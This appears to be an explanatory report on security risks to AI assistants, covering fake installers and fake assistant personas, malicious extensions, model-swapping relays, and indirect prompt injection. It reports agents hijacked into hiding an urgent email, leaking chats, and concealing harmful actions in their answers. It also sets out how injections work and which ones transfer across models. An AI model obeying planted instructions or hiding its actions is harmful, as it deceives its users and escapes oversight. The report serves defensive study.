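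The cost of attacking a network is falling quickly. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and planted no way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's blog post puts the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. For an earlier simulated network, the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which would cost far more at professional rates.

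These figures probably understate the cost of breaking into OpenAI or Google. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real intruder also has to get in, stay hidden, and turn the access into money. But the fact that the safeguards were off may soon matter less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's finding that openly downloadable models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass, trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that gap holds, criminals will have something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, and assistants that nobody bothered to attack in 2025 may become profitable targets.

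### The monoculture debate

A monoculture is a population that depends on the same system and so shares its weaknesses. Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied this idea from farming to software in *CyberInsecurity* in 2003, when Windows ran on the great majority of the world's computers. They argued that identical machines have the same flaws, so a worm that can infect one can infect nearly all of them, and each infected machine then attacks others. They wanted governments to force more variety into critical systems. Their argument doesn't depend on who published it, though critics could easily point out that the publisher was an industry association that included competitors of Microsoft.

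Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that software variety helps against only some attacks. Many intrusions exploit bad settings, and a monoculture makes these easier to prevent because experts can work out one secure configuration for everybody. Other attacks abuse trust between machines, for instance with stolen passwords, and succeed even when the machines run different products. Variety does help against attacks on programming errors, but Birman and Schneider favored creating it automatically within a single product. For example, an operating system can load a program at a different place in memory on each machine, so that an attack written for one copy crashes the next.

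Everyone who uses a given model gets the same weights, so a flaw in that model can affect all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers maintain several model families that fail in different ways, which limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. This helps less if most users stay on the default model.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, partly changed his mind. In *Software Monoculture* (2010) he observed that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. He added that running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and that two varieties add little diversity compared with the thousands in natural populations. A mixed network can also be less secure, since an attacker may enter through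 its weakest part.

Schneier's point about the Storm worm is much weaker for assistants. Differences on the user's side protected some Windows computers while others were infected. But if an intruder rewrites the system prompt on a provider's servers, the user's choice of firewall makes no difference. How much each user loses depends partly on the permissions they have granted, but every user receives the attacker's instructions, which makes assistants more of a monoculture than Windows was in this respect.

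The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on a small number of models as a source of "single points of failure". It also suggests that models from different companies may be becoming more alike, which would weaken the case for using several.

A large provider, however, has an advantage in defence, because it can spend more on security and fix a flaw for every user at once. Windows users in 2003 each had to install a patch, and many never did. Automated defence is getting cheaper, as is attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites the final of a 2025 American government competition in which AI systems searched software for 63 planted flaws without human help. They found 54 and produced accepted patches for 68% of those, at about $152 per task. A provider can run such systems on its own source code before an attacker sees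 the product.

The loss model shows how much more secure a large provider has to be. If harm is proportional to the number of victims, concentration is better as long as the large provider has any lower probability of compromise (q) than the small ones. If harm grows as the power 1.5 of that number, a single large provider has to be at most half as likely to be compromised as each of four independent small ones. That seems achievable against ordinary criminals. It is more doubtful against governments and malicious employees, because a bigger company is a more valuable target for a government and has more employees who could be malicious. No known study compares how often large and small AI providers are compromised, so the arguments on both sides rest on plausibility.

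The CrowdStrike outage also complicates the point about patching everyone at once. CrowdStrike's ability to update millions of machines within minutes was a security feature, but it also spread the fault. Releasing changes to a small group of users first would limit such an accident, but everyone else would have to wait longer for an urgent fix.

### Whether separately built models fail together

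The benefit of dividing users among assistants depends on how likely an attack that works on one assistant is to work on the others, which probably varies a lot between attacks. A signing key stolen from one company doesn't help an attacker against another, so the likelihood there should be close to zero. It is higher for hidden instructions in a web page, because wording that works on one model often works on others.

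Different assistants can miss the same attacks, partly because some inputs are hard for every model. If two assistants each missed the hidden instructions in 10% of malicious emails, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% of the emails would get past both. But if a tenth of the emails were especially well disguised, and each assistant missed 82% of those and 2% of the rest, each would still miss 10% overall, while 6.8% would get past both.

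Ghanem states this in general form for a model that writes code and another that checks it. If b is the chance that the first makes an error in a given situation and t is the chance that the second misses it, then

chance that an error escapes = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The failures of two systems are positively correlated whenever the same situations are hard for both. Knight and Leveson found this effect in people decades ago, when they had programmers write 27 separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Models' failures are likely to be even more correlated, because models learn from much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites a study of some 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models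 made broadly the same mistakes. He also cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models improve.

If that trend continues, buying from a second company will provide less and less protection against attacks that work through text. Ghanem notes that a different vendor usually means different safety training but not different underlying data. Ordinary deterministic software is a more independent check on the errors it can detect. A rule that blocks payments to new recipients, for example, still works when an email manipulates the model. But most of this evidence concerns mistakes in code and test questions, and mistakes under attack could be more or less correlated.

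### Whether a second assistant protects its user

Individuals increasingly use several assistants each, which is different from the population being divided among them. About 20% of AI app users have at least two, according to Apptopia (2026). *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic from the OECD's AI team, finds that people who visit smaller chatbots almost always also visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These users are evidently adding assistants more than replacing them, so they remain exposed to whatever happens to the leading ones.

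Whether this makes a person safer depends on how they connect the assistants. The following figures again assume a 1% chance a year that an attacker compromises any one assistant:

| Arrangement | Chance of loss, r = 0 | Chance of loss, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant can read and send mail | 1% | 1% |
| Two assistants can each read and send mail | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| One assistant can send mail only if the other approves | 0.01% | 0.5% |

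Giving a second assistant its own access to the same mailbox nearly doubles the risk, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. Correlation between compromises reduces the damage here, since some of them coincide. If everybody connected all four assistants in the earlier example to their mail, the expected number of victims would rise from 10 million to about 39 million a year. An extra assistant adds this risk only if the user gives it access to something worth stealing.

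Having one assistant check the other is far safer in theory, but correlation between their failures also harms this arrangement most, raising the chance of loss fiftyfold. An automatic reviewer from the same company as the agent, like the one Anthropic now uses by default in Claude Code, probably shares more weaknesses with the agent than an outside reviewer would. An outside reviewer can prevent an unwanted payment, but it has to see the email it is approving, which gives a second company, and anyone who breaks into it, a copy of the correspondence.

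For most people, the sensible use of a second assistant is to separate tasks. For instance, one could handle mail while the other answers health questions and has no access to any account. The chance that one of the two is compromised is still about 2%, but the attacker gets only half of what a single assistant would have held. A second assistant can also serve as a backup during an outage, and it needs no permissions until the first one fails.

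## Fake apps, fake installers and fake assistant personas

People who want to try a new AI assistant usually start by searching for its name online, and criminals buy adverts on those searches. *Fake AI, real malware*, from the security firm Sophos, reviews incidents from the year to the end of June 2026, mostly at companies whose computers Sophos monitors. It counts 38 in which attackers used or abused AI. Thirty of these involved counterfeit AI software, and Claude was the bait in 26.

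### From the advert to the stolen login

In a typical case, someone looking for a coding assistant clicked an advert, or a search result that attackers had pushed up the rankings, and landed on a site whose address resembled the provider's. The site's polished installation guide included a command to paste into the computer's command line, and that command downloaded and ran the attackers' program. Security firms call this trick InstallFix. It is a variant of ClickFix, which uses a fake error message or a fake CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) to get the user to paste the command. Neither trick needs a flaw in Windows or macOS, because users run the command themselves.

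Many people install genuine coding assistants by pasting a command from a web page. In *LLMShare*, a report for the browser security company Push Security, Maharaj (2026) argues that AI tools have made this routine for people who can't tell a safe command from a malicious one.

The payloads in these campaigns vary. In one case Sophos describes, the first command fetched a Windows package named "claude", and a second ran code directly in memory and tried to take over the browser's process. Other victims got a repackaged "claude.exe" that loaded malware. The most common payload is an infostealer, a program that collects whatever logins it can find and sends them to the attacker. On one Mac, an infostealer took browser cookies, saved passwords, Telegram sessions and the keys to cloud accounts, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*.

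The cookies are often worth more than the passwords because they can include login tokens, which may let the thief in without a password or a second factor. Someone who installs a fake copy of Claude can therefore lose their real ChatGPT account, along with the stored conversations and any mailbox connected to it. Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware* cites an IBM estimate that more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins from devices infected with this sort of malware have leaked onto criminal markets.

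Some impersonators trick people into handing over payment or login details without using malware. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails from a sender named "ChatGPT" that warned of a lapsing subscription and linked to a form for credit card details. As many as 100,000 of these emails were sent in a day. In another campaign, in April 2026, people at more than 2,000 organisations received emails about supposed violations of Claude's usage policy. The links probably led to a fake Microsoft login page that captured tokens, but the final page was no longer available when Microsoft investigated.

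The search engine has the first chance to stop an advert. In late 2025, a Google-verified advertiser ran about 400 adverts for a fake version of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, according to Graphika's *Malicious Commands*. The advertiser was an Estonian company registered in 2019, with no significant revenue or employees. The company did exist, so the verification was accurate in that respect, but it evidently didn't establish whether the company had the right to distribute OpenAI's browser.

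Graphika saw another burst of fraudulent adverts in April 2026, on searches such as "get claude code". Many of the sites behind such adverts were only days old. A rule that new sites can't advertise software under a famous name would catch a good share of them, though it would also hinder some honest newcomers. But reviewers may never see the adverts shown to victims. Maharaj found them hard to reproduce, probably because the attackers had limited them to certain places or times.

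If the advert gets through, ordinary security software can still stop the malware. In Sophos's impersonation cases, the decisive protections responded to how the malware arrived and what it did, regardless of the AI branding. Rapid7, another security company, also caught a fake Claude installer with its existing detection rules. This helps organisations because they already own such tools.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Sophos sells these protections and an attack that nobody detected would not have become one of its cases. Home users also rarely have analysts watching their computers. Consumers probably owned most of the devices in the largest campaign Microsoft describes, which targeted more than 66,000 devices in a single run in March 2026. The malware in that campaign did nothing suspicious until the user clicked "Continue", so automated tests that can't click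 would miss it. It also carried a fraudulently obtained signing certificate, and signed malware tends to get fewer detections in its first hours.

Genuine assistants also make detection harder. Of 86 cases that Sophos initially tagged as involving AI, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural alarms. A coding agent that downloads packages and runs commands behaves much like an intruder. A company that relaxes its detection rules to avoid interrupting programmers also relaxes them for fake assistants.

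### Lures on the provider's own website

Sophos repeats the standard advice to install AI tools only from the provider's confirmed web address. Attackers have responded by putting lures at that address. ChatGPT and Claude let users publish conversations, small web pages and customised assistants, which appear under chatgpt.com or claude.ai alongside the provider's own pages.

In May 2026 Maharaj found adverts on searches for "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" and misspellings such as "cvhatgpt". The adverts could reach people who already use ChatGPT and search for its name to get there. They led to a real chatgpt.com page, where an attacker had used ChatGPT's code display feature to build a fake notice saying that heavy traffic had caused an outage and offering a desktop app instead. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another site, where the "app" was malware. Above the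 notice were two buttons, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which hinted that a user had made it, but only to people who knew what the buttons meant. An automated scanner that visited the download site got a virtual reality company's page instead.

Attackers can also target people who aren't looking for AI software. Huntress, a security firm, describes a Mac user who searched in December 2025 for a way to clear disk space and found shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations near the top of the results. Attackers had steered each conversation to a harmful "fix" before publishing it. The attack exploits trust in the assistant's advice as well as its web address, and Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that many people would follow such advice without checking it.

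Attackers can also publish a fake assistant persona on the real assistant's site. OpenAI's site hosts custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have named and given instructions. In September 2026 attackers published one called "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official model. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that it answered anything users typed with essentially the same message, that ChatGPT was having problems and they should use a "backup domain". That link opened a fake security check with a command to paste. The command installed a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker search files, watch the screen and use the webcam and microphone.

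*Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Huntress had handled at least 40 incidents connected with the page behind that link, but could confirm that the custom GPT was the starting point in only two. Those two show that the method used by "Plus 5.6" works, but the others may have started elsewhere, so they should not all be attributed to it.

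In all these cases, checking the address of the first page would not have exposed the attack. Checking again one click later would have worked for the fake outage notice and "Plus 5.6", because both sent the victim to another site. The check is therefore worth repeating just before downloading, but that is when people are least likely to repeat it, because the first page has just passed. Checking the address doesn't help when the shared conversation itself contains the harmful command.

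Zorz's simpler rule is that no legitimate website will ever ask a visitor to paste something into a command line. This is excellent advice for most people, but the claim is false, since makers of coding tools ask visitors to do exactly that. Programmers need a narrower rule, such as taking the command only from the provider's own documentation and not following an advert to get there.

Takedowns help, but attackers can rebuild quickly. OpenAI removed "Plus 5.6" on 25 September, and researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign two days later. In July 2026, a page published on claude.ai and made to look like the download page for Claude's desktop app led to infections in a campaign that hit more than 29 organisations. Anthropic removed the page that month, but Huntress kept seeing incidents through August from the site the page had pointed to, so removing a lure doesn't necessarily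 disable the rest of the operation.

Providers could do more about user-made pages. Anthropic labels every public one as user-generated and unverified, but readers can easily ignore the notice. It would be better to move these pages to a visibly different address, so that readers could again assume OpenAI wrote any page on chatgpt.com. Blocking download links on user-made pages would also help. Both changes would make honest sharing a little worse, and a determined attacker could still write out a command in plain text. Search engines could also refuse adverts that lead to chatgpt.com unless OpenAI is paying for them, which would remove the main route to "Plus 5.6" without affecting people who share conversations with friends.

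### Extensions that pose as assistants

A browser extension can convincingly imitate an assistant because it can work alongside the real one. In December 2025, the security company OX Security reported two extensions that claimed to bring ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek into Chrome. According to CyberInsider, they had 600,000 and 300,000 installs. They asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics" and then copied whole conversations, the addresses of open pages and session tokens. Microsoft found activity from such extensions at more than 20,000 organisations.

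The larger of the two carried Google's "Featured" badge, which is supposed to show that an extension follows good practice. Both were still in the Chrome Web Store the day after OX Security reported them, but they were gone by the time Mishcon de Reya published *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) in late January. Ratings are no more reliable than the badge. A fake Perplexity extension that intercepted its users' searches had 4.7 stars and an install count of 10,000, and Sophos found it on the computers of four customers.

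A sidebar suits a fake assistant particularly well. Users expect an assistant there to read the page, so a request for that access raises no suspicion, and some browsers now put a genuine assistant in the same place. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes a campaign of extensions that posed as assistants and had 260,000 users, though Ubergizmo (2026) gives more than 300,000. The most popular was "Gemini AI Sidebar", with 80,000 installs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake AI Assistants in Google Chrome Web Store Steal Passwords* reports that another, "AI Assistant", posed as a Claude extension, and that the Chrome Web Store had featured several of the group.

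These extensions show why store review misses so much. Chrome's current rules forbid extensions from running code fetched from elsewhere, so that reviewers can inspect everything an extension will do. The AiFrame extensions displayed a web page from the attackers' server inside their own panel. ITdaily's *Malicious AI extensions in Chrome steal data from hundreds of thousands* explains that this let the attackers change what the assistant did without submitting an update. A cruder method is to publish a harmless version, wait for people to install it, and add the harmful part later.

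Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, give some idea of how often review fails. They examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released in 2025 up to mid-September, and found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported. This rate of 2.8% is a minimum, since their methods would have missed some. It is also a limited guide to harm, because a single extension with 600,000 installs can do more harm than the other 153 combined.

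Reading an extension's permissions before installing it doesn't help much. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) presents an extension designed to introduce vulnerabilities through ChatGPT. It needs only the clipboard, access to the ChatGPT page and a connection to the attacker's server. "ChatGPT for Google", an extension with more than two million downloads, requests much more.

An organisation can allow only extensions it has approved. Individuals are probably safest using the assistant on the provider's own site without an extension, because even a legitimate extension lets another company read the conversation.

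No known study gives comparable counts for copies of assistants in phone app stores. Phones separate apps from one another fairly strictly, so a fake app would mostly collect what its users type into it. That could still be a lot, judging by what people told the chatbots in the King's College London trial.

### Whether lures follow popularity

Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May 2026, and 49% of them posed as ChatGPT. This is the best available count of fake AI software, but it covers only Kaspersky's customers, who may not resemble everyone else. It also includes "potentially unwanted" programs, which can be more of a nuisance than a threat. The number of people harmed is unknown, because a detection usually means that the security software blocked the attack.

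The breakdown by name is more useful than the total. Here it is next to Sensor Tower's estimate of each assistant's share of users at the end of May:

| Assistant | Share of users | Share of Kaspersky's detections | Detections relative to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 49% | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Claude | 10.3% | 18% | 1.7 |

The number of fakes roughly follows an assistant's popularity, but relative to how many people use each, attackers are nearly three times as likely to use Claude's name as Gemini's. Sophos's cases skew heavily toward Claude, which appears in 26 of 38.

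A likely reason is that fakes follow demand for installers, which the number of users only roughly indicates. Many people get Gemini with an Android phone or Google's office software, so they never have to look for it. Programmers have to install Claude Code, often by pasting a command, and their computers hold keys to company systems, so they are better targets. Sophos's customers are companies, so its cases would overrepresent programmers.

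New products attract fakes quickly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026, an attacker took about 45 minutes to set up a fake project page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with DeepSeek's logo and real test scores. Microsoft recorded the first victim about four hours later. DeepSeek had published no official V4 page on GitHub, so the fake had no official GitHub page to compete with in search results. Four days after the launch, the fake and two copies of it held three of the top four places in one Google search for the model's files on GitHub. The attacker had also included a file written for AI-assisted search engines, hoping that assistants would recommend the download.

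Microsoft found the identical malware loader under names borrowed from GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi, Grok and several others. Changing the name takes an attacker almost no effort, so almost any assistant, however small, is now worth impersonating this way. Switching from ChatGPT to a smaller rival won't protect anyone from fake installers. It may increase the risk, because each new assistant requires another search and download, while someone who keeps using an app already on their phone is rarely exposed to fakes.

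Malware disguised as AI services is a fast-growing version of an old fraud, but it is still only about a twelfth as common as malware disguised as messaging and meeting apps. Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) counts 33,300 attacks of the AI kind on small and medium-sized businesses in the first four months of 2026, almost five times as many as a year earlier. Over the same months, Kaspersky blocked almost 415,000 attacks that used the names of Telegram, WhatsApp, Zoom or Microsoft Teams, a number that had barely changed.

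### Resellers that serve a different model

All these fakes steal from people who believe they have the real product. A reseller can sell a counterfeit that keeps working for months. Many developers reach models through a relay, a service that passes their requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, often for less than the official price or from countries where the official service is unavailable. The relay can read and change everything that passes through it, and it can send requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this substitution is hard to detect because the customer sees only the text that comes back.

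Auditors therefore use fingerprinting: they ask a set of chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers through the code behind 187 academic papers, then tested eight model names at three of them. Of the 24 combinations, 11 appeared to use a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the researchers tried the method on services whose true models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce about one false alarm.

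Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like fraud, because they pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company. Careless routing or fingerprinting errors seem more likely in those cases, and the researchers say that a match supports substitution but doesn't prove it. The damage can be serious whatever the cause. On questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions from all three resellers scored about 37%.

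A customer might still not notice the substitution. One reseller appeared to serve a small model in place of GPT-4o-mini, and that model scored within two percentage points of the real one on a test of graduate-level science. The scores differed widely only on harder mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and the apparent substitute 3.3%.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, repeated the exercise with current models at 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model answers correctly and several cheaper models miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably worse answers than the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With samples this small, a gap of that size would occur about 7% of the time even if price made no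 difference, so a low price is only a hint of worse answers. The worst relay correctly answered 41% of the Opus questions, all of which the official model answered correctly.

A single test isn't enough. When Wu and colleagues retested the relays 11 to 18 days later, six failed again, two failed for the first time, and three that had failed before passed. One of the new failures charged the official price. Some of its answers were correct, but others gave the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded, as if part of the traffic were going to an older model. Partial swaps like this are easy to hide. In simulations where a closely related model gave a quarter of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra, the test caught the swap only 4% of the time.

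Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and account balances confirmed that at least one of them charged for the excess. The extra tokens may be made up to inflate the bill, or they may be real instructions that the relay adds to every request and bills to customers without showing them.

A relay that can rewrite a model's answers can also send malicious commands to an agent. *What the Middleman Delivers* found no planted malicious content in 3,332 responses. However, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 similar services, of which 9 inserted malicious tool requests and 18 misused customers' credentials. The two results are compatible because, if about 2% of relays insert such requests, a sample of 20 has a 65% chance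 of containing none that do. Wu and colleagues also sent only simple requests, without the credentials or long sessions that might trigger an attack.

Four of the 20 relays returned requests to use a tool after the researchers had switched tools off, although most of these requests came from a single service. The researchers advise developers to enforce such restrictions in their own software, where the relay can't override them. If providers cooperated, they could also sign each answer cryptographically so that customers could detect changes. For now, the dependable way to get the advertised model is to buy it from the company that runs it or from a distributor that company names.

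## Hijacking a genuine assistant through what it reads

An attacker can reach even a user who has installed the real app and pays the real provider, because the assistant reads text written by strangers. The attacker only needs to put a few sentences where the assistant will read them, and can do this without a fake website or a stolen password.

### An email that hides another email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check their inbox for anything urgent. One message is about a contract deadline that is about to pass. Another looks like ordinary marketing but contains a paragraph written for the assistant.

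1. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the recent messages, including the attacker's.
2. The surrounding software adds all of them to the text the model is reading, after the system prompt and the user's request.
3. The attacker's paragraph tells the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.
4. The model treats this as part of its task and uses the mail tool to mark the message as read.
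5. It then writes a tidy summary that mentions neither the deadline nor the instruction.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario they used in a public competition. The user gets a plausible answer from a genuine app, but an important message in their mailbox is no longer marked as unread. Because no data has left the account, a safeguard designed to detect data theft would miss the attack.

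### Why the model obeys

Models infer the source of text more from how it sounds than from its label. Ye and colleagues also tested if this confusion predicts when a model will obey a command. They framed the same command, to upload a private file, in 212 ways inside web pages that an agent had to summarise. They then measured how strongly the model's internal activity registered the command as the user's own words.

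Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when that signal was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. The command never changed, so the framing must account for most of the difference. The same measurements showed that the further into the text a provider's standing instructions appeared, the less the model registered them as the provider's, so a warning near the end of a long system prompt may have little effect.

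A model can resist a planted command because it recognises that the text came from outside, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on this resemblance, which would explain why they resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones. The team measured internal activity only in four open models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may differ.

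An assistant can follow an injection while working on a task even when it can recognise that injection if asked to look for one. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, gave 15 models the same web pages in two separate tests. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection, and in the other it had to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test.

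### Attacks on assistants in wide use

In August 2026, security researcher Rony Utevsky of Adversa showed that Grok, xAI's assistant, could leak a user's conversations when asked to summarise a web page. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Utevsky disguised instructions on the page so that safety filters detected nothing harmful. Grok followed the instructions and sent personal information to a web address the attacker controlled. The leaked data could include the user's location, according to *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026).

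Adversa told xAI about the problem on 3 June and tried twice more in August, but SecurityWeek reports that xAI did not respond. Grok was still leaking data when the story came out. A related attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password earlier the same week.

Researchers demonstrated both methods, and there is no public sign that criminals had used either. But the Grok attack needed only the assistant's ability to open a web address to steal the conversation, so even a user who had never connected a mailbox could be affected.

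*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Adding a paragraph for the assistant takes the sender almost no effort, so we can't infer from these emails that any assistant obeyed them. But at least one injection did serious damage, when instructions in the title of a bug report led to a tampered release of the coding tool Cline.

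Planted instructions are also common on the web. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier or keyword rules had flagged as suspicious. Three models voted on each page and judged that 58,036 contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. The count doesn't show how common such pages are on the web as a whole, because the researchers looked only at flagged pages. When they replayed a sample of the injections against seven models, the original wording succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks.

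Respectable companies write such instructions too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending visiting agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. An assistant that trusted text from well-known companies would have had no reason to refuse these requests.

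### Planted text that persists

In the email example, the attacker's influence ends with the conversation, but it can last much longer if the assistant has a memory. Suppose text on a web page causes an assistant to save a note that the user prefers a certain investment company. The software adds that note to later conversations along with the user's real preferences. Weeks later, when the page may no longer exist, the user asks about pensions and the assistant gives a slanted answer.

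Planting such notes can be easy. Chu cites an experiment in which researchers used only ordinary queries to insert false entries into agents' memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That rate measures how often the entries were stored, not how often they caused harm. In another experiment Chu cites, planted entries changed the steps an agent took in later tasks.

In a case from November 2026, planted text kept shaping an assistant's output outside the laboratory. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) describes hidden instructions that changed how an AI agent behaved. They came with Haiou, a bundle for getting around the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports that Haiou also altered the standing instructions the agent trusts, so that the agent kept inserting adverts for another company's AI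 gateway, a service much like the relays described above. Antivirus software has no malicious program to find, because the changes were ordinary sentences in prompts and configuration files.

Haiou changed the agent's settings, not its notes from past conversations, so it isn't quite a poisoned memory. It was also conspicuous, because people can see an advert. A slight preference for one pension fund would be much harder to spot. Few readers in the e-book experiment noticed when a chatbot steered them covertly.

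Mass-market assistants have had weaknesses in similar places. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) reports that the security company Tenable found three flaws in Gemini, all of which Google has fixed. One was in the feature that personalises search. It is hard to say how well current assistants resist this kind of attack, because none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that span several sessions. The success rates below come from single sessions.

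### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection is a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, an agent used tools such as email or a home automation system. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an innocent task, one place where the participant could insert text, and a harmful action that the participant had to get the agent to take. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could watch it respond and revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

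To succeed in the competition, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and conceal the attack in its final answer. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. Seven scenarios used only the program, so the competition didn't enforce concealment in those.

All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. Participants eventually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the competition ended, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

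Without the concealment rule, these success rates would have been roughly two to four times as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer hid the attack in about half of those. The more robust models took the action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and hid it in 24% to 46% of those. Some users would catch the attacks that weren't hidden, but the experiment with hijacked agents described earlier suggests that most would not.

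Other features of the competition made attacks easier than in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the user had asked for and what tools the assistant had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks within a single exchange, though attacks that develop over several exchanges could succeed more often. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them more vulnerable.

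### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

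Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack good enough to beat strong safety training exploits something general about how models follow instructions, while weak models fall to simpler tricks. The sample of forty-four is small, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, but the difference is too large to dismiss. An attacker who wants to reach the users of many assistants would evidently do best to develop the attack against the best-defended one. Users of that assistant are well protected from attacks that criminals wrote for weaker ones.

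One participant used nearly identical wording in 63 successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of overlap with a different method, using software to rewrite real injections from the web separately for each of seven models, with up to 64 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant. Attacks succeeded against it on about 314 of 1,024 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against all six other models. If the models' failures had been independent, attackers would have beaten all seven on only about 127 tasks. The wording could differ from model to model, so the models shared vulnerable situations more than vulnerable phrases. This overlap makes one company's assistant less useful as a check on another's.

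### How current models do

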